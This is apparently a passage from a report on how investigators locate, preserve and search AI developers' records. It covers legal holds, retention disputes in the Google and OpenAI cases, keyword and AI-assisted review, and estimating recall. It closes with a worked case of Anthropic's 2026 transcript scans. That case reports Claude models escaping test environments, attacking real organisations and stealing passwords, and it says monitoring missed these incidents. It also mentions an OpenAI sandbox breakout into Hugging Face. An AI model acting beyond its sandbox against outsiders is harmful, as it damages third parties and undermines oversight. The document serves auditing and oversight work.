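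If the international rule were applied to AI developers, an auditor could not simply accept a testing partner's letter saying that it had searched its transcripts and found nothing. The auditor would ask who searched, in which stores and how, and would check some of the work. If the partner refused, the auditor should report a scope limitation, which means that the auditor was unable or not allowed to examine part of the subject.

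The comparison with a financial audit is imperfect because nobody has a total against which to check safety records. A group's accounts combine every subsidiary's figures, so the lead auditor starts with a list of entities and a total that their figures must add up to. An independent testing firm doesn't appear in the developer's group accounts as a subsidiary, and a small affiliate that a financial auditor could reasonably skip may have run the only test of a dangerous capability.

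An internal audit function could maintain much of this list between outside investigations. Gomez and colleagues describe an "audit universe", an inventory of every area, process or system that internal auditors might examine. In their example, the auditors take a risk, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks, trace the steps by which it could cause harm, and list the unit responsible for stopping it at each step. This method is good for finding safety-relevant teams, but it will miss a unit that nobody connects with a known risk, so auditors should combine it with the payroll and payment checks.

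### Restricted projects and reorganisations

A list of units and systems is most likely to have gaps where a company has deliberately limited who knows about a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive algorithms and new products. According to the report, employees developing the o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project. The company was reasonably worried about theft, but employees outside the project could not have told an investigator much about it.

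Reorganisations can also scatter a team's knowledge. In May 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and moved its members into other research groups. The outlets did not report that any records had disappeared, but anyone who wants the team's files now has to find out where each person and shared folder went.

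Investigators who rely on one spokesperson to learn what records a company holds may get incomplete answers, because that person may not have asked the teams who know. The clearest example comes from the publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Crane-Newman's press report *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* describes an internal operation called Project Giraffe, which was supposedly meant to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. OpenAI chose an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to testify for the company about it. In January 2026 the judge found that he was unprepared and could not answer basic questions, and ordered him to testify again in April. The publishers claim his second testimony revealed that OpenAI could search its training data and chat logs, which it had denied for two years. OpenAI calls the allegations false, and the court papers redact what he admitted.

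### Stopping deletion

Once investigators know where records are, they need a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to an investigation or lawsuit. In the United States, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. Its lawyers send a notice to the custodians (the people and teams that hold records) and ask them to confirm that they have read it. The notice doesn't stop programs that delete records automatically, such as one that removes old transcripts every night, so engineers must switch off automatic deletion separately. This step is easy to forget. Maatman and colleagues warn that traditional holds miss short-lived and system-generated data, and recommend controls that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product.

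A company can lose important records by delaying a hold even briefly. If a system keeps transcripts for 30 days and the hold begins on 15 June, the oldest surviving transcript is from 16 May. For an incident that lasted throughout May, the company has lost 15 of the 31 days, including the start, which investigators usually most want to see. Gomez and colleagues describe this kind of loss in their sample audit finding, where the company had purged key data under its ordinary retention rules before the investigation began. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days, but that helps only if someone or something flags the right sessions.

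Records are also often lost when employees leave. A company may routinely close a former employee's account, wipe the laptop for the next user and delete the mailbox some weeks later. An investigator can compare payroll's list of leavers with the list of people under the hold to find anyone it missed. This won't recover messages on a leaver's own phone, or explain a folder of results that only the leaver understood. Developers also delete training datasets, as OpenAI did with two collections of books, so a hold that covers only messages and documents is too narrow.

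Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced, a judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may impose the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime.

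### Google's deleted chats

Google's antitrust cases produced the most detailed findings on how disappearing messages affect an investigation, though they are not primarily about AI record-keeping. The U.S. Department of Justice said in a court filing that Google let employees use a "history" button to control whether chats were preserved. Google generally kept a chat for between 30 days and 18 months if history was on, but deleted it after 24 hours if history was off. The government sued Google in October 2020, and according to the filing the 24-hour deletion continued until 8 February 2023.

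Courts largely accepted the government's account of the problem. In separate cases about Google's app store, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) restated its earlier finding, made after hearing witnesses, that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant chats. Trial testimony added evidence that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed legal privilege to keep communications secret. The court also described a widespread understanding within Google that staff should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation. Judge James Donato told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google. The jury found against the company, though nobody can tell how much the chats influenced the verdict.

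Judge Amit Mehta saw no need to sanction Google in the government's case about internet search because he found the company liable on other evidence. But he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail, the ABA Journal reported. He also criticised Google's "communicate with care" initiative, in which employees added lawyers to messages and marked the messages as privileged, according to The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). Google denied mishandling evidence, and had changed its chat policy in 2023. In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, also declined to impose sanctions in a case about online advertising but said she was not condoning Google's deletions, IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) reported.

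How well an AI developer's surviving messages represent what happened depends largely on who chose which ones to keep. If a failing disk destroys a tenth of a company's chats, the rest may still be a fair sample. But if employees turn history off before discussing something awkward, the surviving chats will make the company look better than it was. An investigator can ask for the retention settings and a record of when people changed them, which may survive even when the messages don't.

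### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

Whether to preserve records was harder to decide in the publishers' lawsuit, because the records belonged to users who had often asked for their deletion. The New York Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted a significant portion of the logs from its Free, Plus and Pro services since 27 December 2023, the day the Times sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described this allegation in its order of 16 May 2025 in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025).

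In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She instead asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete, as Law360's *OpenAI* reported. By May the company had not told her whether it had taken or would take steps to do so, and on 13 May she ordered it to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete. That order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), was much broader than her January suggestion. OpenAI might have avoided it by making a specific proposal.

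OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. This objection was serious, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and anything a company stores can leak. OpenAI put the logs in a separate secure system that only a small legal and security team could open. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), Wang said repeatedly at a hearing that the logs would not become public and that the order was "not forever". She also clarified that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

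On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported his view that one could infer that some users delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving logs would understate the infringement. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 chats, 1,000 of which reproduce an article, if users delete 40% of the infringing chats and 10% of the others, 600 infringing chats and 89,100 others remain. The infringing share falls from 1% to about 0.67%, so even a random sample of the remaining logs would underestimate the original share by about a third. Nobody could measure the real deletion rates without keeping at least some of the deleted chats.

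The two sides eventually agreed to end the broad order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains the publishers had identified. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it came after OpenAI had stored months of other people's conversations.

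The dispute about deletion resumed in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of responses in violation of the order. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that they also accused the company of hiding samples of tens of millions of chats for two years. OpenAI denied violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). One proposed sanction would bar it from relying on a sample of 20 million chats. These are claims by opposing parties, but they illustrate why a data map should list samples and copies as well as the original logs. An extract that a research team has forgotten may be the only surviving copy of records that an automatic rule deleted.

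### Logs too large to keep, and records nobody made

Developers often say that they cannot keep everything, and the investigator should ask them to show how much storage would cost. A developer whose agents complete 10 million runs a day, with transcripts of 200 kilobytes each, would produce 2 terabytes of transcripts a day, or 730 a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a full year's transcripts would cost $14,600 a month, which is trivial for a large developer. But if the developer also recorded the model's internal calculations, and these took 1,000 times as much space, storing a year of them would cost $14.6 million a month, which is a good reason not to keep them all.

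A developer might keep a random 1% of runs instead. A sample that size works well for estimating how often a model does common things, but poorly for finding rare incidents. If 50 runs in a year involved an attempted break-in, there is about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that the sample contains none of them. The developer should also keep every run that its monitoring software flags, and record its flagging rules so that investigators can judge what the software would have missed.

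A legal hold cannot preserve records that were never made. For this reason, the 2025 order did not affect API customers whose inputs and outputs OpenAI never logs. A decision that executives made by phone, or a test whose transcript the engineer never saved, also leaves no direct record to preserve. Investigators can still question the people involved and look for indirect traces, such as a calendar entry or a charge for computing time. A data map should therefore list the activities that produce no records, so that readers do not take an empty folder as evidence that nothing happened.

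### Showing that a record has not changed

Investigators also need to show that a file has not changed since they collected it. They do this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single comma in a transcript gives a completely different hash, and no one has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The investigator calculates the hash on collection, stores it where the company cannot alter it, and later recalculates it to check that the two match. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar check to verify that the model a developer released is the one its safety team tested.

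People can add entries to an append-only log but aren't supposed to change old ones. One way to expose changes is to calculate each entry's hash from its own text and the previous entry's hash. Altering entry 5 of 100 then changes the hashes of entries 5 to 100. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them to hide the change, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries, so the developer can do this even for very sensitive records.

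A chain of custody records who collected each file, when and from which system, who received it next, and whether anyone converted or filtered it. An investigator can use it to trace a missing attachment to the day somebody exported the mailbox without attachments.

All three methods protect a record only from the moment of capture. If an engineer falsifies a transcript on 3 March and the investigator hashes it on 10 March, the hashes will still match in June. OpenAI has already had a case of falsified transcripts. A hash also cannot reveal a file that someone deleted before collection, or an event that the logging software never recorded. Numbering entries in sequence helps expose later deletions, provided the software assigns the numbers before anyone can remove an entry.

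Developers can shorten the time in which someone could change a transcript undetected by having a separate system, run by administrators outside the testing team, hash each transcript as the model produces it. For older records, the best check is a copy that the team never controlled, such as the cloud provider's machine log or the outside tester's own transcript. If the two copies differ, the investigator has to find out which one someone changed, and the chain of custody may show who could have done it.

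## Searching documents and logs, and estimating what was missed

Once a company has preserved its records, someone has to pick out the relevant ones, often a few thousand among a million or more. Investigators usually search by keyword, read the files of chosen people, train software on reviewers' decisions, or have a language model review each document. Large searches often combine these methods. All of them miss some relevant records, so a careful investigator also samples the documents that the search did not select to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

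### Keyword searches

A keyword search returns every record that contains certain words, or a combination such as "sandbox" within ten words of "escape". It takes little effort, the investigator and the developer can agree on the terms in writing, and anyone can repeat it. It suits logs well because software usually records the same kind of event in the same way. Filtering a scheduler log for jobs that used more than 1,000 chips, for example, should return all of them, unless the log's format changed during the year or one cluster's log records chips in groups of eight.

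Keywords are much less reliable for emails and chats, because people describe the same thing in many ways. The best-known test is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They studied a database of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for further searches as often as they liked. The searches ended only when the lawyers stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

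Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of the whole would have required too much reading. They instead sampled the parts they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results. Over the 40 requests measured, average recall was 20% and average precision 79%. Recall on single requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. True recall may have been even lower, because the calculation left out any relevant documents in the parts Blair and Maron did not sample.

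The lawyers saw only the documents their searches returned, and about four-fifths of those were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect a problem. Other searchers have also overestimated how much they found. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, while average recall was 7%.

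Most of the missing documents used words the searchers had not thought of. The lawsuit concerned an accident, which the people involved tended to call a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everybody knew why they were there. One technical system appeared under five names, including "wire warp", "air truck" and "Roman circle method". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours following these names from document to document and stopped because they ran out of time. They also found relevant documents with misspelled search terms.

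Searchers miss more relevant documents when they add required terms to narrow the results. Suppose 70% of the relevant documents contain one word and 60% contain another. If the two words occur independently, a search that requires both will find 42% of them. Blair and Maron also allowed for the chance that the searcher doesn't think of one of the words, which reduced the figure to about 13% in their example.

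Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text retrieval, replied that the searchers could have found more by accepting a larger share of irrelevant results, for example by broadening their terms or using the system's ranking of results. He was probably right, but broader searches would have required far more reading. Searches for some single words in that database returned more than 10,000 documents, a quarter of the total.

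The experiment covered one lawsuit and used software that is now 40 years old, but the reasons its searches missed documents would all apply at an AI developer. An engineer may describe a model's escape from a test environment as "weird network behaviour" and refer to the model only by its code name. A keyword search also can't find words in an encrypted attachment, or in a screenshot or a photograph of a whiteboard unless software has first converted them to text.

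Language models can suggest search terms, but they have not yet matched experienced searchers. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compared keyword queries by several models with queries people had written to find research papers. The best model, OpenAI's o1 from late 2024, had average recall about 15% below that of the human queries, though newer models may have closed some of the gap. An investigator can probably find better terms by taking code names from the data map and reading a few dozen records already known to be relevant.

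### Collecting custodian by custodian

Investigators often start by choosing people and collecting their mailboxes, chats and folders. If they read everything a key engineer wrote in the week of an incident, they don't have to guess which words the engineer used in order to search for them. This works well for short periods and small groups, but it fails when nobody names the right person or when the records belong to no one in particular, such as those in an automated alert channel or a store of transcripts.

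Employees often link to shared documents where they once attached files, and searches commonly miss these documents. An investigator who collects the message gets the link but may not get the document, or may get a version edited after the message was sent. The request should ask for linked documents and their version history.

This method also separates related records. Suppose a tester enters a strange result in a spreadsheet, an engineer opens a ticket about network traffic, and a manager writes "same as last time, fine to launch" in a chat. Together, the three records show that the company knew of a defect before release, but a reviewer who sees only the manager's files will probably mark the chat as irrelevant. Investigators can avoid this by giving one reviewer everyone's records from around the time of an event, in chronological order. That takes a lot of work, and they can do it only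 for events they already know about.

### Classifiers trained on reviewers' decisions

In technology-assisted review, people read some of the documents and label them relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words and other features distinguish the two groups, and ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant. It may learn that "weird network behaviour" is a sign of relevance even though nobody thought to search for that phrase. Reviewers read the highest-ranked documents next, and the software learns from those decisions too. In continuous active learning, a common version of the method, this continues until new batches contain very few relevant documents.

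The study by Grossman and Cormack is the most influential evidence for software-assisted searching. It uses a 2009 exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, for documents that matched mock legal requests. A senior lawyer settled disputes over which documents were relevant. Grossman and Cormack compared five software-assisted searches by two teams with an estimate of what law students and professional reviewers would have achieved by reading every document.

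| Subject of the request | Recall, software-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, software-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and betting | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
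| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The two teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average. Their advantage in average precision was much too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the software-assisted searches were generally more complete.

People miss relevant documents even when they read everything. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65% relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% debatable. The 65% included a message whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am, which a reviewer had rejected under the request about destroying documents.

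Not every product can be expected to perform this well. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the exercise's eleven teams that they thought most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack belonged to the team that ran four of the five searches. The manual reviewers read samples of about 7,000 documents per request, and the study used these to project their performance on the whole collection. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge these choices, and argue that the projection probably overstated the manual reviewers' performance, since people pay less attention when relevant documents are rarer.

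Durusau (2011), in *The Information Explosion and a Great Article by Grossman and Cormack*, read the study as evidence for helping human reviewers rather than as a defeat for human review. That seems fair, because in four of the five searches a person read every document the team handed over.

A classifier is weakest on records unlike any that the reviewers labelled. If all the labelled examples concern one model, it may rank messages about another model, with a different code name, near the bottom. Images and two-word chat messages contain little text for it to use. It also usually scores each document separately, so it would miss the launch decision in the example of the spreadsheet, ticket and chat. If reviewers label some examples incorrectly, the classifier can learn to repeat their mistakes.

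### Review by language models

To review documents with a language model, a lawyer writes instructions that describe what counts as relevant. The model then labels every document and usually gives a reason. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of this method that used GPT-4 in a live legal matter, points out that senior lawyers already write such instructions for human reviewers. The model needs no labelled examples, and it can often recognise a euphemism from its context.

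The fullest recent test appears in a working paper that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. Keeling, a co-author, summarises the paper in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which makes both of the tools compared. Redgrave took 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry and set a difficult standard, counting a document as relevant only if it contained evidence that a company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing and controlled substances. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either tool's results and found 73 relevant.

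The language-model tool, called aiR, found 64 of the 73 relevant documents in the sample, for recall of 88% and precision of 29%. A team of 24 reviewers who used an older classifier found 47, for recall of 64% and precision of 39%. The aiR review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, and the team's review took about 1,123 hours. The recall figures are rough because the sample had so few relevant documents. Their 95% intervals are 78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the team.

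Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unequal because human reviewers could reject the older classifier's selections, but nobody could reject aiR's. If the reviewers have the final say in both cases, recall is 59.5% for aiR and 64% for the older classifier. If the software decides alone, recall is 88% for aiR and 97% for the older classifier.

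Cormack and Grossman's argument about the reviewers is convincing, since the reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The 97% is less impressive, because the older classifier reached it by selecting about 34,000 of the 45,000 documents, which they accept would probably cost too much in practice. They also report that their own classifier, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, performed about as well as aiR. They have an interest in that result, as Relativity has in Redgrave's.

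The expert also took a second look at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and aiR had marked relevant. This time he could see aiR's reasons, and he changed his mind on 10. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, notes that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents by his own revised standard. Cameron adds that nobody checked whether aiR's reasoning was correct or only persuasive, or whether it could also have led the expert to reject documents he had marked relevant.

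In another 2026 study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared aiR with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. aiR's performance varied with the type of document, and it was less consistent at sorting documents by issue than at judging relevance. An investigator who needs to know which of five defects a message concerns should therefore test aiR's sorting by issue separately.

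These results may not carry over to a developer's files. The opioid litigation was widely reported, so the model's training data may have covered it, but the instructions would have to explain an unreleased model and its secret code name. A tool that passes only text to the model will miss screenshots. A model that receives one document at a time can't connect records, and an agent's transcript can be too long to process at once. If an agent scans a network, guesses a password and downloads a file, and the software splits the transcript between those steps, each part may look like ordinary work.

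When a collection is very large, investigators may also use a quick filter first and then review the results more carefully. Anthropic's 2026 scan of its test transcripts, for example, had two stages. Each stage can miss relevant records, so if the filter passes 90% of them and the review identifies 90% of those, overall recall is 81%.

American judges accepted technology-assisted review more than a decade ago. But as of early 2026, no court had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). A company that uses generative AI this way will probably have to prove that its search worked.

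### The elusion test

Reviewers usually check a search by taking a random sample of the records it set aside as irrelevant. This is called an elusion test, and it estimates elusion, the share of all the set-aside records that are relevant.

Suppose a search of 1,000,000 documents returns 100,000. Reviewers read all of these and find 9,000 relevant. They then read a random sample of 2,400 from the remaining 900,000 and find 6 relevant.

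- Elusion is about 6 ÷ 2,400, or 0.25%.
- The search therefore missed about 0.25% of 900,000, or 2,250 relevant documents.
- Recall is about 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 2,250), or 80%.

The search missed a fifth of the relevant documents, even though its elusion was only 0.25%. For the Redgrave study, Keeling reports elusion of 1% for aiR and 3% for the human team, although the human team missed more than a third of the relevant documents. Anyone who receives an elusion figure should ask for the number of documents it is based on and convert it to recall.

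The sample could easily have contained a few more or fewer relevant documents by chance. A sample of 2,400 would contain six or more relevant documents only 2.5% of the time if the true elusion were 0.09%, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.54%. These two rates are the ends of a 95% interval, and they correspond to about 830 and 4,900 missed documents, or recall of about 92% and 65%. Reading four times as many documents and finding 24 relevant ones would narrow the interval for recall to roughly 73% to 86%.

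Samples of about 2,400 documents are common because, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers became fixated on 2,399, a sample large enough to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In this example, 2 points would be 18,000 documents, twice as many as the search found. The actual margin is smaller when relevant documents are rare. Here it is about 0.2 points, which is still 1,800 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples can measure recall. It also criticises them for testing only the software, when keyword searches and human reviewers can miss as much.

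#### What the calculation assumes

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. The calculation assumes that the sample was drawn at random from all 900,000 documents, including unreadable files and images, and that the reviewers recognised every relevant document in it. If they recognised only six of nine relevant documents, the search missed about 3,375 relevant documents and recall was 73%.

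It also assumes that the reviewers correctly judged the 100,000 documents that the search returned, of which they rejected 91,000. If 1,000 of the rejected documents were relevant, recall would again be about 73%. The elusion test could not reveal this, because it samples only the 900,000 documents that the search did not return.

This happened in the Redgrave study, where the human team ran the standard check by sampling the documents it had set aside. The result suggested that the team had found 100% of the relevant material, but a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the team lost the document and the software learned from the wrong label, and the standard check could detect neither problem. Investigators can avoid this by sampling the whole search population, including what reviewers rejected,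 and by giving the sample to someone who took no part in the first review.

### Rare and serious records

An elusion test works fairly well when a search has found thousands of relevant documents. It is a poor way to tell whether a search missed any of a handful of serious documents, such as reports that a model broke into another company's computers.

Suppose a search finds 10 such reports and sets 900,000 records aside. Reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the set-aside records and find no more. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a sample with no relevant records can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. If 0.1% of the set-aside records were relevant, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the investigator can rule out only rates above about 0.1%, which is 900 of the 900,000 records.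 Recall could be anywhere from about 1% (10 out of 910) to 100%. The same sample would be reassuring if the search had found 9,000 reports, because missing 900 would still leave recall at about 91%.

The table shows how likely that sample of 3,000 is to contain at least one serious record.

| Serious records among the 900,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
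| 10 | 3% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 63% |
| 900 | 95% |

Reviewers would have to read about 86,000 documents to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 30 such records. At a minute each, that would take more than 1,400 hours. Reviewers might also overlook a record when they reached it. Grossman and Cormack cite research on visual searches in which people made many more errors when the targets were rare.

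#### Stratified sampling

Investigators can find serious records with much less reading if they know where those records are likely to be. In stratified sampling, they divide the set-aside records into groups and sample some groups more heavily than others. Suppose that 20,000 of the 900,000 records are transcripts of runs in which an agent had internet access, and that these include 24 of the 30 serious records. A sample of 3,000 from this group has about a 98% chance of containing at least one serious record, compared with about 10% for a sample of the same size from all 900,000.

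The investigator must still sample the other 880,000 records and weight each group by its size. Otherwise the estimate will cover only places where someone already expected trouble, as Blair and Maron's did. If the investigator chose the wrong groups, stratification may do little better than simple random sampling for rare records.

#### Planted test records

An investigator can also take a working copy of the collection and plant records in it that are known to be relevant, without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds 40 of 50 planted records, it detects about 80% of records of that kind, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 90%. This method works however rare the real records are, because the investigator decides how many to plant.

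The weakness of testing a search with planted records is that they reflect what the investigator imagined. If the investigator writes 50 transcripts in which an agent openly discusses breaking in, the search may find them all and still miss an agent that breaks in without comment. Transcripts of real incidents, with the names and dates changed, are a better test. The investigator should also plant some difficult cases, such as a screenshot, a transcript split across several files, and a message that uses only a code name. Keeping a separate list of the planted records lets the investigator remove them afterwards, so that nobody mistakes them for evidence.

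#### Two independent reviews

Two reviewers who work separately will catch some of each other's mistakes. If each misses 30% of the relevant records and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. But their mistakes are often related. A euphemism that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other, and two language models that follow the same instructions will probably both miss records that the instructions don't cover. It is therefore better to combine different methods, such as a classifier and a review by an engineer who worked on the project. Investigators can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many records both missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) does this with a method for estimating the size of populations.

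Reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack recalculated results from a study in which two professional teams separately reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team considered relevant, the two teams agreed on only 28%. Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from doubt about what the request covers. If the reviewers discuss a few hundred disagreements before the main search, they can settle the doubtful points and rewrite the instructions. The recall estimate will still depend on whose judgment counts as correct, so the investigator should name that person when reporting it.

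#### Records outside the search population

All these estimates cover only the search population. If an outside testing firm held another 3,000 relevant records that nobody collected, the search in the elusion example would have found 9,000 of about 14,250, or 63%, which is below the 95% interval. A larger sample of the 900,000 would narrow the interval but would not reveal the 3,000 uncollected records.

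## A worked case: Anthropic's searches of its test transcripts in 2026

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic searched its test transcripts for cases in which a Claude model had reached the real internet and interfered with somebody else's systems. The first search missed a serious incident because it didn't include the relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap within weeks and searched far more widely, but it hasn't published enough to establish how many incidents the wider search could have missed.

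### The July scan

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. According to the software developer Willison (2026), this inspired Anthropic to double-check its own logs. Anthropic began the check on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after noticing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents. It began notifying the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, but had still not reached one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) on 30 July.

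All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude then attacked real organisations, mostly on the assumption that they were part of the exercise. One incident spanned four runs, in which Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Together, the three incidents accounted for six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

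Anthropic's earlier checks could easily have missed something so rare. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. It had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts. It did not give the sample size, but a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a random 10% about a 47% chance.

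Nobody else had reported the intrusions either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed them, and Irregular did not know about the open connection. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It has since asked outside testers to isolate their test environments, check them before each evaluation, state which targets are allowed, and monitor runs as they happen. These measures should prevent some incidents and expose others sooner, but they do not require testers to keep the transcripts that a later search would need, or to give Anthropic copies.

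### The transcripts that the scan left out

Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so a reader would reasonably have assumed they were all such runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing, Anthropic came across another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's machine in January, collected passwords and read one person's personal information.

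This was a coverage failure. Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an "agentic search" in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, an AI agent decides where to look and what to open. This saves time because the agent doesn't open everything, but nobody can tell which stores it skipped unless someone asks it to record where it looked. Anthropic has not explained why the agent missed this set.

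A list of Irregular's exercises would probably have exposed the gap. The January run was a different exercise in the same Irregular environment as the other three incidents, so once Anthropic had found those, it had an obvious reason to check every run in that environment. Anthropic could have asked Irregular how many exercises it had built and how many times each had been run, then compared the totals with the transcripts in the scan. Preparing the files for METR seems to have served a similar purpose by accident, because Anthropic had to go through its stores again.

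The omission also meant that Anthropic's July report dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months too late. Anyone using the report to work out when the company could first have noticed the open connection would have started in the wrong month and looked at the wrong models.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The new set included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It also included transcripts from reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks during training, and logs from subagents, to which an agent delegates part of its work.

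Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of those scanned, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

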